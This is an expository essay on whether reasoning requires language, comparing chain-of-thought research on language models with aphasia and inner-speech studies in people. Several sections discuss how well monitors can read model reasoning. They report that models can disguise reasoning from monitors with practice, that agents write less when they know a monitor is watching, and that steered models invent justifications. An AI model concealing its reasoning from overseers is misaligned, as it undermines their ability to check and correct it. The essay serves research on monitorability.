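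Some models have since become able to answer more accurately when given filler text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. Adding the numbers improved accuracy in many of the models, most of all in Gemini 3 and Claude Opus. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiplication from 98.5% to 100%, but didn't significantly improve GLM-5's accuracy on either task.

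Filler can also help models that developers haven't trained to reason in writing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models on sums whose numbers they first had to recall, as they would to add the number of US states to the atomic number of carbon. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This is expected from the network's design, because each position can use only the tokens that come before it, so the model can't work on the question before reading it.

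These gains are mostly small, and none comes close to the 39 points that worked examples added to PaLM's score on GSM8K in 2022. The difference probably comes from what the steps contain and from the chance to build each step on earlier ones. Still, the results weaken the inference, which Wei and colleagues could safely make about older models, that a trace helps because of the reasoning written in it. In current models, a little of the improvement may come from the extra positions instead.

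### Tasks that need the trace

The theorems about fixed depth imply that some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies this to practical tasks, arguing that a standard transformer has to write down intermediate results to complete any sufficiently long series of dependent steps.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. Earlier experiments had shown models using a hint without mentioning it. Emmons and colleagues repeated such experiments but made the hidden behavior hard enough that the model had to work something out before acting. The models then wrote out their reasoning, where a monitor could read it. They could learn to disguise it, but only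 with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

This helps explain why the evidence on traces looks so inconsistent. A model needs to write about a hint only when it can't use the hint in one pass and has to calculate with it. Whether it relies on the written reasoning to compute its answer depends on how hard the task is for that model, so results from easy tasks are weak evidence about hard ones.

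OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 support the same conclusion. Testers asked Astra to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing another task. According to the system card, which the blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always found the working in its reasoning trace. The post objects that irrelevant mathematics is unusually easy to find. A trace could contain some of the computation but leave out its purpose, just as someone plotting a revolution can keep a useful notebook of train times without writing down what the trains are for.

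### How much models can do without writing

Language models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. Researchers now often measure performance without chain of thought as a time horizon, roughly how long a skilled person would need for the hardest problems the model can solve this way. In *Measuring No CoT Math Time Horizon* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes on mathematics problems, and that the figure was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026.

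*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of recent models by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before Astra solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. When Astra was released, the institute's estimate for it was about 30 minutes.

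These figures warrant caution. According to the system card, Astra may have seen some of the test problems during training, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI also doesn't let the public run Astra with its reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test on new problems.

A network with a horizon of 40 minutes may also do much less silently than a student does in 40 minutes. Students spend much of their time trying approaches that fail. A model that has learned to recognize the type of problem can skip that search and do only the few remaining steps. This would be amortized computation, and a network that relies on it could still be unable to follow a long list of swapped cups.

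Better prediction of text seems to be the main thing driving no-CoT performance up. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A plausible explanation for the link is that writers often state a result without showing how they got it. To predict the result, a model has to work it out within its layers, and training rewards it for getting better at this.

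In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from about 2% to about 14%. Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve how well it reasons without writing its reasoning down. They expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

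An analysis by draganover, posted in early December, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary on a news site, the evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models. The summary puts the estimated time horizon of an unreleased OpenAI model at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and says the trend would reach an hour in 2027.

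The correlation alone doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the improvement, since newer models also tend to be larger and to have better training data. Perplexity also may not explain Astra's score. According to Barlark, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above a line that draganover fitted to earlier models. A gap that large suggests that something besides better prediction helped Astra, though seeing the test problems in advance could also produce it. The gap looks smaller against OpenAI's own line because OpenAI included Astra in the fit, which pulls the line toward Astra's score.

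### What is known about Astra

One candidate is Astra's design. Just before the model's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues objected to the alarm over the report but didn't deny the looping. They said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details later.

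Pachocki also estimated that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps in a row as GPT-4 before it writes a token. That could help with a problem that was just out of reach, but the model would still need text for problems that take thousands of steps.

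Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' view that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter traces. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so spends less text revisiting them. He points out that Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol, another model in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, to perform about as well, and nobody concluded that Sol was doing hidden reasoning.

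Raschka's explanation probably accounts for some of the change, but not all of it. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less when they have information that a monitor is reading, and this has nothing to do with making fewer mistakes. Making fewer mistakes in a written trace also wouldn't by itself make a model better at answering without one. OpenAI's researchers attribute the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to the architecture. This is compatible with the finding by Pachocki and colleagues that architecture can improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, provided that Astra's loops are as limited as OpenAI says. To find out whether the loops contributed to the drop, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops.

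### Tasks on which writing makes things worse

On some tasks, models do better without a reasoning trace. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks by choosing six kinds on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse, and testing whether chain-of-thought made models do worse too.

The best-known human result is verbal overshadowing, in which describing a person makes them harder to recognize later. In Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler's 1990 experiment, 38% of people who had described a bank robber from a video picked him out of a lineup, against 64% of those who hadn't. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment for a paper published in 2014, they found the effect again, but its size depended on timing. It was about 4 percentage points when people described the robber soon after the video, and about 16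 points when they described him 20 minutes later, just before the lineup.

| Task | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar | Worse when they look for rules | Worse |
| Recognizing a face | Worse after describing it | Worse |
| Learning categories that have exceptions | Slower when they explain as they learn | Slower |
| Judging whether two statements can both be true | Worse when they explain first | No worse, and often better |
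| Judging how far a glass can tilt before water spills | Worse in words than by imagining the movement | No clear change |
| Choosing the best apartment from many features | Worse after deliberating | No worse overall, and sometimes better |

The losses were large in the first three tasks. On the letter strings, GPT-4o fell from 87.5% correct to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly, although they are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. When GPT-4o had to match a face to the same person among five similar pictures, writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2%.

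In the category task, the model learned to sort vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature usually indicated the right group, and a unique detail such as the license plate identified the exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list of vehicles to learn the groups when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. It seems to have kept looking for a general rule when memorizing the vehicles would have been quicker.

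Liu and colleagues explain the other three by differences between people and models. A person comparing apartments has to remember dozens of features and may give too much weight to the ones that come to mind, whereas the model has the whole list in its input. People can imagine tilting a glass, an ability that words can disturb, but the models had no such ability. On the contradictions, the models did so poorly without reasoning that reasoning could hardly make them do worse.

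The human findings can therefore help identify tasks on which reasoning might hurt models, but they don't reliably predict which ones will. Even when both people and models do worse, the causes may differ. A witness has to describe a face from memory, and the description may interfere with that memory, but a model can still look at the picture after describing it. The tasks on which both do worse may simply all depend on many small cues that are hard to put into words, so that a written description keeps only some of them. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones may have learned when not to put such cues into words.

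### Comparison with blocking inner speech

Preventing a language model from writing out its reasoning takes away much more than having a person say "Monday" over and over to suppress inner speech. The person can still spend a minute on a tower puzzle, picturing a move, rejecting it and picturing another. A standard model without written reasoning has to start its answer after one pass through its layers. It loses the series of steps as well as the words, so a large drop in its accuracy isn't evidence that it needed language.

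| Intervention | Words | Steps that build on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Articulatory suppression in people | Mostly blocked | Still possible |
| Forbidding a model's trace | Gone | Only those that fit within the layers |
| Filler in place of the trace | Gone | The same, with more work side by side |
| Paraphrasing the trace | Changed | Still there |

This difference may account for much of the contrast in the results. Repeating a word made adults only slightly worse at tower puzzles, whereas erasing the reasoning traces of He and colleagues' models lowered their scores by more than 50 percentage points. Having people repeat a word and also limiting them to a few seconds per problem would match the model experiment more closely, though their brains could still go over each problem several times.

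The experiments on models also lack a control like tapping. A reasoning model is trained to write before it answers, so forcing it to answer at once puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which may account for some of the drop in performance. If further training in answering directly reversed part of the drop, the missing steps wouldn't have caused that part.

To copy suppression more exactly, researchers would have to remove a model's words but keep its steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a design that comes close, in which models learn to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The model still writes each token and reads it back, so it can build one step on another. If such a model did as well on a task as one that reasons in English, the task would require somewhere to put intermediate results but wouldn't require words.

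## Reasoning without the language system

Aphasia, which is caused by brain injury, most often a stroke, can take away much more of a person's language than repeating "Monday" does. Some people with severe aphasia can no longer tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence. If people reason in sentences, these people should reason badly, and healthy people's language areas should become more active as logic problems get harder. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*.

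### Finding the language network in each person

The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when people understand or produce language. Its position varies from person to person, and some parts of it border areas with other functions. Averaging many brains can blur the boundaries between them, so Kean and colleagues located the network separately in each participant.

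Participants read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Reading either one involves recognizing letters and working out sounds, but only sentences have word meanings and grammar. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *The Language of Thought is not Language*, an earlier summary of the work. Within five broad regions, they kept the 10% of points that responded most strongly to sentences compared with nonwords. They chose these points using half of the data and measured the response in the other half, so that chance high readings couldn't inflate the result.

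The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. People with damage to it tend to score lower on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To locate it, the researchers had participants remember which squares had lit up in a grid of 12, and compared brain activity in trials with eight squares to trials with four.

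### Logic problems in the scanner

Twenty-nine adults did both of these tasks, and some of them did each of three kinds of logic problem:

- **Finding a rule (17 people).** Participants saw one list of digits turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and guessed what the same rule would do to a new list. After eight problems they learned the rule and applied it to two more lists. Other rules added 2 to every number or removed repeats.
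- **Judging syllogisms (23 people).** Participants judged whether a conclusion followed from a rule and a fact. In an easy one, the rule was that a large block is never yellow, the fact was that this block is large, and the conclusion was that it isn't yellow. A hard one kept the rule, but the fact was that the block is yellow and the conclusion was that it isn't large. Half of the problems used nonwords, as in "If the tep is ag".
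- **Finding the odd picture out (17 people).** In the hard puzzles, participants had to work out how geometric patterns were related. In the easy ones, the odd picture was obvious at a glance.

Easy and hard syllogisms use similar sentences, so comparing the two should isolate the effort of deduction from that of reading. The numbers below are differences in percent signal change. For scale, the language network's response was 1.55 higher for sentences than for nonwords.

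| Comparison | Language network | Multiple demand network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule, minus applying it | 0.26 (p = 0.02) | Clearly stronger response |
| Hard syllogisms, minus easy | −0.04 (p = 0.71) | No significant difference |
| Hard picture puzzles, minus easy | 0.15 (p = 0.12) | Clearly stronger response |

Finding a rule raised the language network's response, but only by about a sixth as much as sentences did. The response was no higher than when people read nonwords.

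The syllogisms are harder to interpret. The language network was active during both easy and hard ones, as it must be when people read. Subtracting one response from the other removes whatever they have in common, so the network could have been doing some deduction in both. This seems unlikely, because the network responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length that posed no logical problem. fMRI is also slow, and Kean and colleagues accept that electrodes inside the brain might detect brief uses of language that a scanner misses.

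Hard syllogisms did activate other frontal and parietal areas. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a later paper by Kean's team, reports that a set of frontal areas is separate from both the language network and the multiple demand network.

*Seeing inferences* had people make simple deductions by watching scenes, and found brain activity much like that in verbal reasoning. It proposes that pictures and sentences both lead to the same nonverbal logical process. Someone who believes that people reason in words could reply that the viewers silently described the scenes. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, researchers used brain stimulation to disrupt either language or reasoning without affecting the other, which answers this objection better.

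### Two people with severe aphasia

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether they are necessary for it. So Kean and colleagues tested two men with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. G.S., aged 50, had a graduate degree and had worked in cybersecurity before a stroke two and a half years earlier. S.A., aged 78, was a former police sergeant who had left school at 15 and whose brain had been damaged by an infection 33 years before.

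| Test | G.S. | S.A. |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding spoken reversible sentences (chance is 40 of 80) | 22 | 30 |
| Understanding written reversible sentences (chance is 40 of 80) | 38 | 46 |
| Judging whether spoken sentences are grammatical (chance is 32 of 64) | 36 | 48 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (chance is 32 of 64) | 44 | 29 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 60 of 66 | 51 of 66 |
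| Judging whether words are synonyms | 137 of 160 | 135 of 160 |
| Naming pictures of common things | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Digits recalled in order | 3 | 2 |
| List rules solved | 39 of 40 | 19 of 25 |
| Matrix puzzles solved | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

A reversible sentence, such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", still makes sense if the two nouns are swapped, so only grammar shows who did the splashing. Both men did fairly well on written reversible sentences in the active voice but got most of the passive ones wrong. They seem to have assumed that whoever was named first did the action.

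The list problems were on paper, and the men wrote their answers. Neither man's performance differed significantly from that of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. They solved the matrix puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern, and scored well above average for their ages (1.8 standard deviations for G.S. and 2.3 for S.A.). G.S. also sketched some of the rules he had found, including one that reversed the numbers.

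Two patients are enough to show that reasoning without the language system is possible, but not how common it is. Kean and colleagues note that aphasia this severe is rare, and that good reasoning in milder cases would be weaker evidence because those patients might be using the language they had left. On the list rules, the patients may have had an advantage over the control participants from practice, because they worked through their rules over several sessions while each control participant did ten in a single session.

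The men also didn't attempt the syllogisms, which they would have had to read. The matrix puzzles require some deduction, but solvers also have to guess at the pattern. The evidence that pure deduction doesn't need the language network therefore comes from healthy brains.

### Earlier cases

The two men's results fit a series of earlier cases. Rosemary Varley, one of Kean's coauthors, and her colleagues had reported that people who had lost most of their grammar could still do arithmetic and reason about causes. In a 2002 study, she described two people with severe aphasia who could find the part that made a Rube Goldberg machine fail. Other patients passed tests of theory of mind, such as predicting what a person with a false belief will do. Some of these studies may share participants, since Kean and colleagues thank S.A. for contributing to neuroscience for more than three decades.

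Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with the result on machines. In *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, Kean, Fung and colleagues showed people videos of unstable towers of blocks and asked them either where most of the blocks would fall or which color was more common. The brain areas that responded more to the question about falling didn't overlap with the language network.

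### When language and reasoning fail together

Larger studies of aphasia seem to point the other way. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) analyzed card-sorting scores from 81 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke. In this test, people must work out whether to sort by color, shape or number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and changes the rule without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of six sorting categories, compared with 4.4 for those without it. People with better comprehension tended to sort better (r = 0.46), and none of the seven people with the kinds of aphasia that most impair comprehension completed more than one category.

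In an overlapping analysis of 60 people, those with aphasia scored 35% on putting pictures in order to tell a story, and the others scored 61%. The scores on finding what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning, were 49% and 69%. After Baldo and colleagues adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury, only the gap on the story task was significant. They took this to mean that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. But they analyzed the two tasks separately, so they didn't show that one gap was larger than the other.

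Kean and colleagues attribute such correlations to anatomy. Areas for language and for other kinds of thinking lie close together, so a stroke often damages both. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the injury, but this doesn't remove the problem, because two injuries of the same size can affect different areas. *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke* (Haldin, Lœvenbruck and colleagues, 2026) supports the anatomical explanation. It links the severity of aphasia to damage in language pathways, and problems with executive control to damage in other networks.

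However, Baldo and colleagues have a good objection to the case studies. They agree that people can reason without grammar, and their own patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well. In their view, the real test is whether someone can reason when they can't connect words with meanings and probably have disordered inner speech too. By that standard, G.S. and S.A. had kept a good deal of language. G.S. could name most pictures, so he may have been able to say "reverse" to himself. S.A. provides stronger evidence because he could name almost nothing, but he still understood many single words.

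The tasks also differ in how much people have to remember. A card sorter has to keep the current rule in mind while the examiner gives one-word feedback, and healthy people seem to use inner speech for this kind of reminder. The list and matrix problems stayed in front of the patients on paper. The patients' success on those problems is compatible with Baldo and colleagues' main claim that language supports reasoning but isn't necessary for it.

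### Inner speech in people with aphasia

Kean and colleagues didn't report whether G.S. or S.A. had any inner speech. Many people with milder aphasia say they have it. In a pilot study, Alexander, Hedrick and Stark texted 23 people with aphasia twice a day, five days a week, for three weeks to ask whether they were experiencing inner speech at that moment (*Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, 2024). On average, they answered yes 78% of the time. They most often used inner speech to remember, plan and motivate themselves.

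That is about three times the share that Heavey and Hurlburt found in young adults, but it doesn't show that aphasia increases inner speech. Alexander and colleagues had no comparison group, and they asked directly about inner speech at fairly predictable times, so participants may have been watching for it. Seven participants scored in the range for latent or no aphasia, 12 had mild aphasia, four had moderate aphasia and none had severe aphasia. The study shows that people can have inner speech despite difficulty speaking, but it doesn't show what happens when most language is lost.

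### Inner speech in the brain

Inner speech uses some of the brain areas that produce speech aloud. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* found more activity in these areas when inner speech felt louder. Brain activity also depends on whether people produce inner speech for a task or spontaneously. Alexander and colleagues describe a study in which Hurlburt's group combined random beeps with brain scans. During the task, activity rose in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps to produce language, and fell in an area that includes the primary auditory cortex. During spontaneous inner speech, the auditory area became more active and the frontal area didn't change significantly. Experiments in which researchers tell people what to say silently may therefore be a poor guide to the inner speech people have while thinking.

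Electrodes in the brain can pick up some of the words people say silently. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded inner speech from the motor cortex, with the aim of helping people who can't speak. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, describes two people with spinal injuries who had electrodes in the supramarginal gyrus, an area involved in processing language. When they said words silently, a decoder identified the right word 79% of the time for one of them and 25% for the other. An area that registers bodily sensation was active when they spoke aloud but not when they spoke silently, which suggests that they weren't moving their mouths during silent speech.

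Decoding a word from someone's brain activity doesn't show that they need the word to reason, just as finding information with a probe in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether the words mattered, researchers would have to decode inner speech during a reasoning task and then disrupt it.

These findings also limit what the scans of logical reasoning can show. Kean and colleagues measured the language network, which processes word meanings and grammar, but silently repeating a few digits may depend more on areas for speech sounds and movement. Participants who silently repeated "seven, five, seven" might therefore have barely raised the language network's response. The scans are better evidence against reasoning in silent sentences than against all use of silent words.

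### What adults can do without the network

The success of G.S. and S.A. shows that an adult can find rules and solve matrix puzzles with the language network largely destroyed. Together with the scans, this is strong evidence against the view that natural language is the medium of all logical thought. Some kinds of reasoning might still rely on words, such as an argument about the wording of a contract.

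The results provide little evidence about whether words support reasoning by helping people remember things or cue themselves. The patients had the lists on paper, so they had little to rehearse. Their digit spans of two and three suggest that they would have struggled to hold the lists in their heads, whereas a healthy person could have repeated the digits silently. Healthy people may still use words on such problems when they can.

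### Learning to reason

Both men had used language for more than four decades before their injuries, so they could have learned to reason with its help and then kept the ability when they lost most of their language. Kean and colleagues leave open whether people need language to acquire logical concepts, but accept that it can help.

Studies of young children have produced conflicting results. Some researchers report that infants who can't yet talk can reason by elimination, concluding that a toy in one of two places must be in the second if it isn't in the first. Others find that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this kind. Those children may lack the necessary language, or they may not yet control their attention well enough for the task.

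Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who grew up deaf without a spoken or signed language. At 32 she received hearing aids and began to learn English. She learned many words but very little grammar. She scored average or better on jigsaw-like puzzles and on copying patterns with blocks, but did badly at arranging pictures to tell a story. On matrix puzzles, she solved every item that only required completing a visual pattern and 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

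Chelsea's results are the opposite of S.A.'s. He lost his language as an adult and still did very well on matrix puzzles. This contrast is what one would expect if language helps to build the ability to reason but isn't needed to use it later. But Chelsea also had no schooling and few of the conversations through which other children learn to explain and compare things. Her parents and sisters, who did well on the same kinds of test, each had at least six years of school. Her case therefore can't separate the effect of missing language from the effect of missing what people usually learn through it.

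## Reading a model's answer before it is written

Researchers can decode and disrupt a language model's internal activity much more easily than a person's brain activity. They can use the model's activity at any token to estimate which answer is coming, then change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

### How probes, steering and forced answers work

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest kinds of probe. They ask a model hundreds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and end each prompt with "Let's think step by step:". They record the activity at the final colon, before the model has written anything, and then let it reason and answer. They average one layer's lists of numbers from questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

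w = average activity before "yes" − average activity before "no"

The result, w, is a direction. For a new question, the cosine of the angle between w and the activity measures how closely the two point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers each, and the averages were (3, 1) before "yes" and (1, 2) before "no". Then w is (2, −1). A new question that produces (1, 3) scores −0.14, which points slightly toward "no".

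To test whether the direction affects the answer or only goes along with it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activity, x, as it writes:

steered activity = x + αw

If α is 1, (1, 3) becomes (3, 2), which scores 0.50. If the model now answers "yes", the push changed its answer. But any large enough push can disrupt a network, so Cox and colleagues also try pushes of the same size in random directions at right angles to w.

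Researchers can also read a model's answer early without a probe, through forced answering. As in the experiments that cut traces short, they stop the model partway through its reasoning, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and check which answer has the highest probability. This is the answer the model would give if it had to stop there, but it might have changed that answer if it had continued.

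### What a probe can detect before a reader

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with what someone could learn by reading the trace. It mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

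Their probe combines activity from all the tokens so far, weighting some more than others. A probe that read one token at a time identified R1's final answer on MMLU 32% of the time, averaged over the whole trace, while the combined probe did so 88% of the time. When they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, it scored 28%, so the combined probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

The reader, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the same part of the trace and judged which option the first model would choose, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't yet show a preference. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy later. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed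 to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". To measure it, they calculated how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace, and averaged the difference between the two rates. A value near zero means the two rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
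| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's written reasoning therefore kept pace with its internal activity on the hard questions but not on the easy ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates, so it would also be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by a constant amount. This means 0.012 doesn't show that the trace revealed everything the probe could detect. The reader's instructions may have widened the gap on MMLU, because the reader had to answer "N/A" when in doubt, while the probe always had to choose an answer.

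Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to reason on R1's output. In the smallest, the probe began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. In R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the probe was accurate almost from the start. Results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were in between and similar to one another. A larger model stores more facts, so the same question is easier for it and requires less reasoning in the trace. Outsiders can't probe the best current models, but those models probably need their traces for even fewer MMLU questions.

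### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If R1 wrote such phrases only for show, they should be just as common when the probe's confidence was high throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish. R1 changed course or questioned earlier reasoning in about 2.0% of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. Outright backtracking was rare in both groups (0.1% and 0.3%). The phrases are therefore associated with real uncertainty, but the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts of belief is too strong.

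The timing of written reconsiderations is less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a sudden change in the probe's reading as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the change. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted.

Stopping early tests how much the rest of the trace mattered. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens.

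### Answers present before the trace begins

Cox and colleagues looked for answers at the last token before the trace in five small models that could reason when asked but weren't reasoning models. The table gives the range across the five. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the trace with dots or with a similar trace that pointed to the wrong answer.

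| Task | AUC before the trace | Changed with dots | Changed with a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Working out the order of objects | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on the object-ordering task, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers as they write the reasoning. This is plausible, but a weak probe can also miss an answer that is already present. The probe's AUC on this task was only 0.690 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, yet none of the 50 answers tested changed when dots replaced the reasoning.

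Steering along w flipped answers more often than random pushes did, especially in the larger models. It also changed what the models wrote. In one case, a model pushed toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model's answer contradicted it.

Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises like the one about Messi show that the model is still reasoning, but toward a fixed conclusion. But in a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, another model classed 108 traces as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which could be the result of steering damaging the model's reasoning. The researchers also kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so w may have flipped some answers directly, without any influence from an earlier decision.

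Cox and colleagues found weaker results for the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model depend more on its trace.

### Decisions about using tools

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did get steering to work on reasoning models, but for a different choice: whether to call a tool. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of available tools, such as a weather service. A probe predicted the model's decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the trace and recovered by the end. Its early prediction matched its final one more than 80%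 of the time.

At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and which decision the steering favored. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Models often wrote a justification for the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3 normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals. On one test set, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen3 had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of those cases, they judged that it had invented facts or wishes to support the call.

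These traces didn't reveal the push that had changed the decision, but they may still have helped produce the new one. The same push toward a tool changed 62% of Qwen3's decisions on that test set when the model reasoned first, and only 29% when it answered directly. The researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning, which gave it more chances to affect the decision. The justification the model invented could also have influenced its decision.

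The early prediction may not reflect a decision by the model. Some prompts offered no suitable tool, and a probe could predict the model's behavior well just by detecting this.

### Whether an early answer is a decision

An early answer can be a guess that changes later in the trace. Boppana and colleagues give an example in which R1 was asked what a line of code does in Python 3. The probe first favored the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer.

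Cox and colleagues' table leads to the same conclusion. On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote its trace, and the models rarely needed a trace to give that answer. Yet a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them.

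This also makes it risky to dismiss steps that leave an answer unchanged. Someone who adds 47 and 38 a second time and gets 85 again hasn't changed the answer, but the second addition could have caught an error in the first. A probe that reads "85" throughout can't distinguish a real check from text that only looks like one.

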